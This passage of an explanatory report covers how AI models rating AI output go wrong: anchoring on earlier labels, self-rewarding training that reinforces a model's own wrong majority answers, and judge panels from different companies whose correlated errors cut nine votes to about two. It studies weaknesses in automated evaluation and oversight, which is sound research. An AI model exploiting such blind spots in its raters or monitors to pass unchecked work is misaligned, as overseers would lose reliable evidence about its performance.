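The same figures show that rechecking labels can fail to improve them. When GPT-4.1 was not shown the earlier labels, it fixed 48 of the small model's mistakes but changed 52 of its right answers to wrong ones. The company would have paid for a larger model to recheck everything and ended up with slightly worse labels. Showing GPT-4.1 the real earlier labels might have saved some of those 52 answers, because half of the earlier labels were right, but the experiment did not test this.

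Warnings in the prompt worked inconsistently. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier assessments removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. The researchers tried the same warning on only one summary, where the earlier scores lowered the new one by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Having the model analyse the text step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is simpler and avoids the problem.

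### Training on one's own ratings

A model can also learn from its own ratings, which saves the cost of having people rate its work. In self-rewarding training, the model writes several answers to each question and rates them, and training then makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The updated model repeats the process.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model is trained on its own ratings and those ratings are wrong. In a common version of this training, the model answers a maths question 16 times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. Suppose 10 of the 16 give the same wrong answer and 6 are right. The wrong answers get 1 and the right ones get 0, so after training the model will give the wrong answer more often. Next time it may give the wrong answer 12 times and the right one 4 times.

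A softer version rewards each answer according to how common it is. Here the wrong answer gets 10/16, or .63, and the right one gets .38. These rewards are less extreme, but the wrong answer still gets more, so training makes it more likely. On a question where most of the 16 answers are right, both versions make the right answer more likely.

Training of this kind should therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to say. This fits the results for Qwen2.5-Math 7B, averaged over six sets of competition-style maths problems. The last column is the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts was right:

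| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's verdicts as a judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| How common the answer is | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Pooled answers of two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| An answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Training a model by rewarding its most common answer raised average accuracy by more than 7 points, but reduced the number of problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts. Its answers became more consistent, including wrong ones. Measuring confidence by agreement between attempts would therefore make the trained model look more confident on problems it had stopped solving.

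Using the model to judge its own answers was by far the worst choice and cut accuracy roughly in half. This shows that self-training can do serious harm when nobody checks the ratings. However, a small model built for maths may be an unusually bad judge, so the result may not generalize to every model that judges itself.

The bias also grew during a single training run on arithmetic problems. Errors in the self-generated rewards accumulated, and more and more of them rewarded wrong answers rather than failing to reward right ones. Tan and colleagues then added artificial errors of each kind to correct rewards. With the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage, and this is the kind of error an overconfident rater mainly makes.

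*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) supports the method with theoretical guarantees for a version in which the reward is the log of the probability the model gives to its own response. This reward favours responses that were already probable, so it should help where those are mostly right, as they were for many of the maths problems. Maths also suits self-training because separate attempts can agree on a number, and the most common one can be rewarded. Essays have no most common answer, so self-training on them has to use the kind of judge that did worst here.

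Tan and colleagues got their best results without an answer key by training two copies of the model on different questions and rewarding answers that were common across both, with extra adjustments for disagreement. This recovered most of the benefit of an answer key. It helped partly because the rewards depended less on one model's confidence, which suggests adding other judges to other uses of self-evaluation.

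### Using other judges

AI companies also use such ratings to measure their own progress. Anthropic's index of AI-led research, published in September 2026, relies on ratings by the company's own models. If the rater's bias is constant, the level of such an index will be wrong but its trend can still be right. Changing the rater could distort the trend too, since even successive versions of Claude differed widely in severity when they marked the Brazilian essays.

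A panel of models from different companies would weaken any one model's preference for its own work, and if the judges made different mistakes, a majority vote would remove most of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct for each pair.

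The value of the panel depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*, a panel of *n* judges is worth about:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one vote if they always make the same mistakes. The average correlation was .391, so the panel counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × .391), or about 2.2 votes. The first five judges already provided nearly two of those. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1 / .391, or about 2.6.

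Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0%, about the same as its best member's 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

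Comparing a panel with its best member is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer doesn't know in advance which judge will be best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main set, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average. But a developer with a few hundred marked examples can usually find a good judge, and running one model costs much less than running nine.

Sentence pairs on which people disagree may also produce more shared errors than a clear-cut programming task would. The result was much the same, at 2.0 effective votes, when the judges chose between two chatbot replies. Kaddour and colleagues saw a similar problem with code. On 87% of the tasks, their three models agreed beforehand about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

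The panel was more useful for measuring confidence than for improving verdicts. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. On the other 681, the panel was right only 63% of the time. A developer could accept the unanimous verdicts and send the rest to people, but errors shared by all nine judges would still get through. Finding those errors requires evidence that the judges didn't produce, such as a test that runs the program or a person's check of a random sample of the accepted work.
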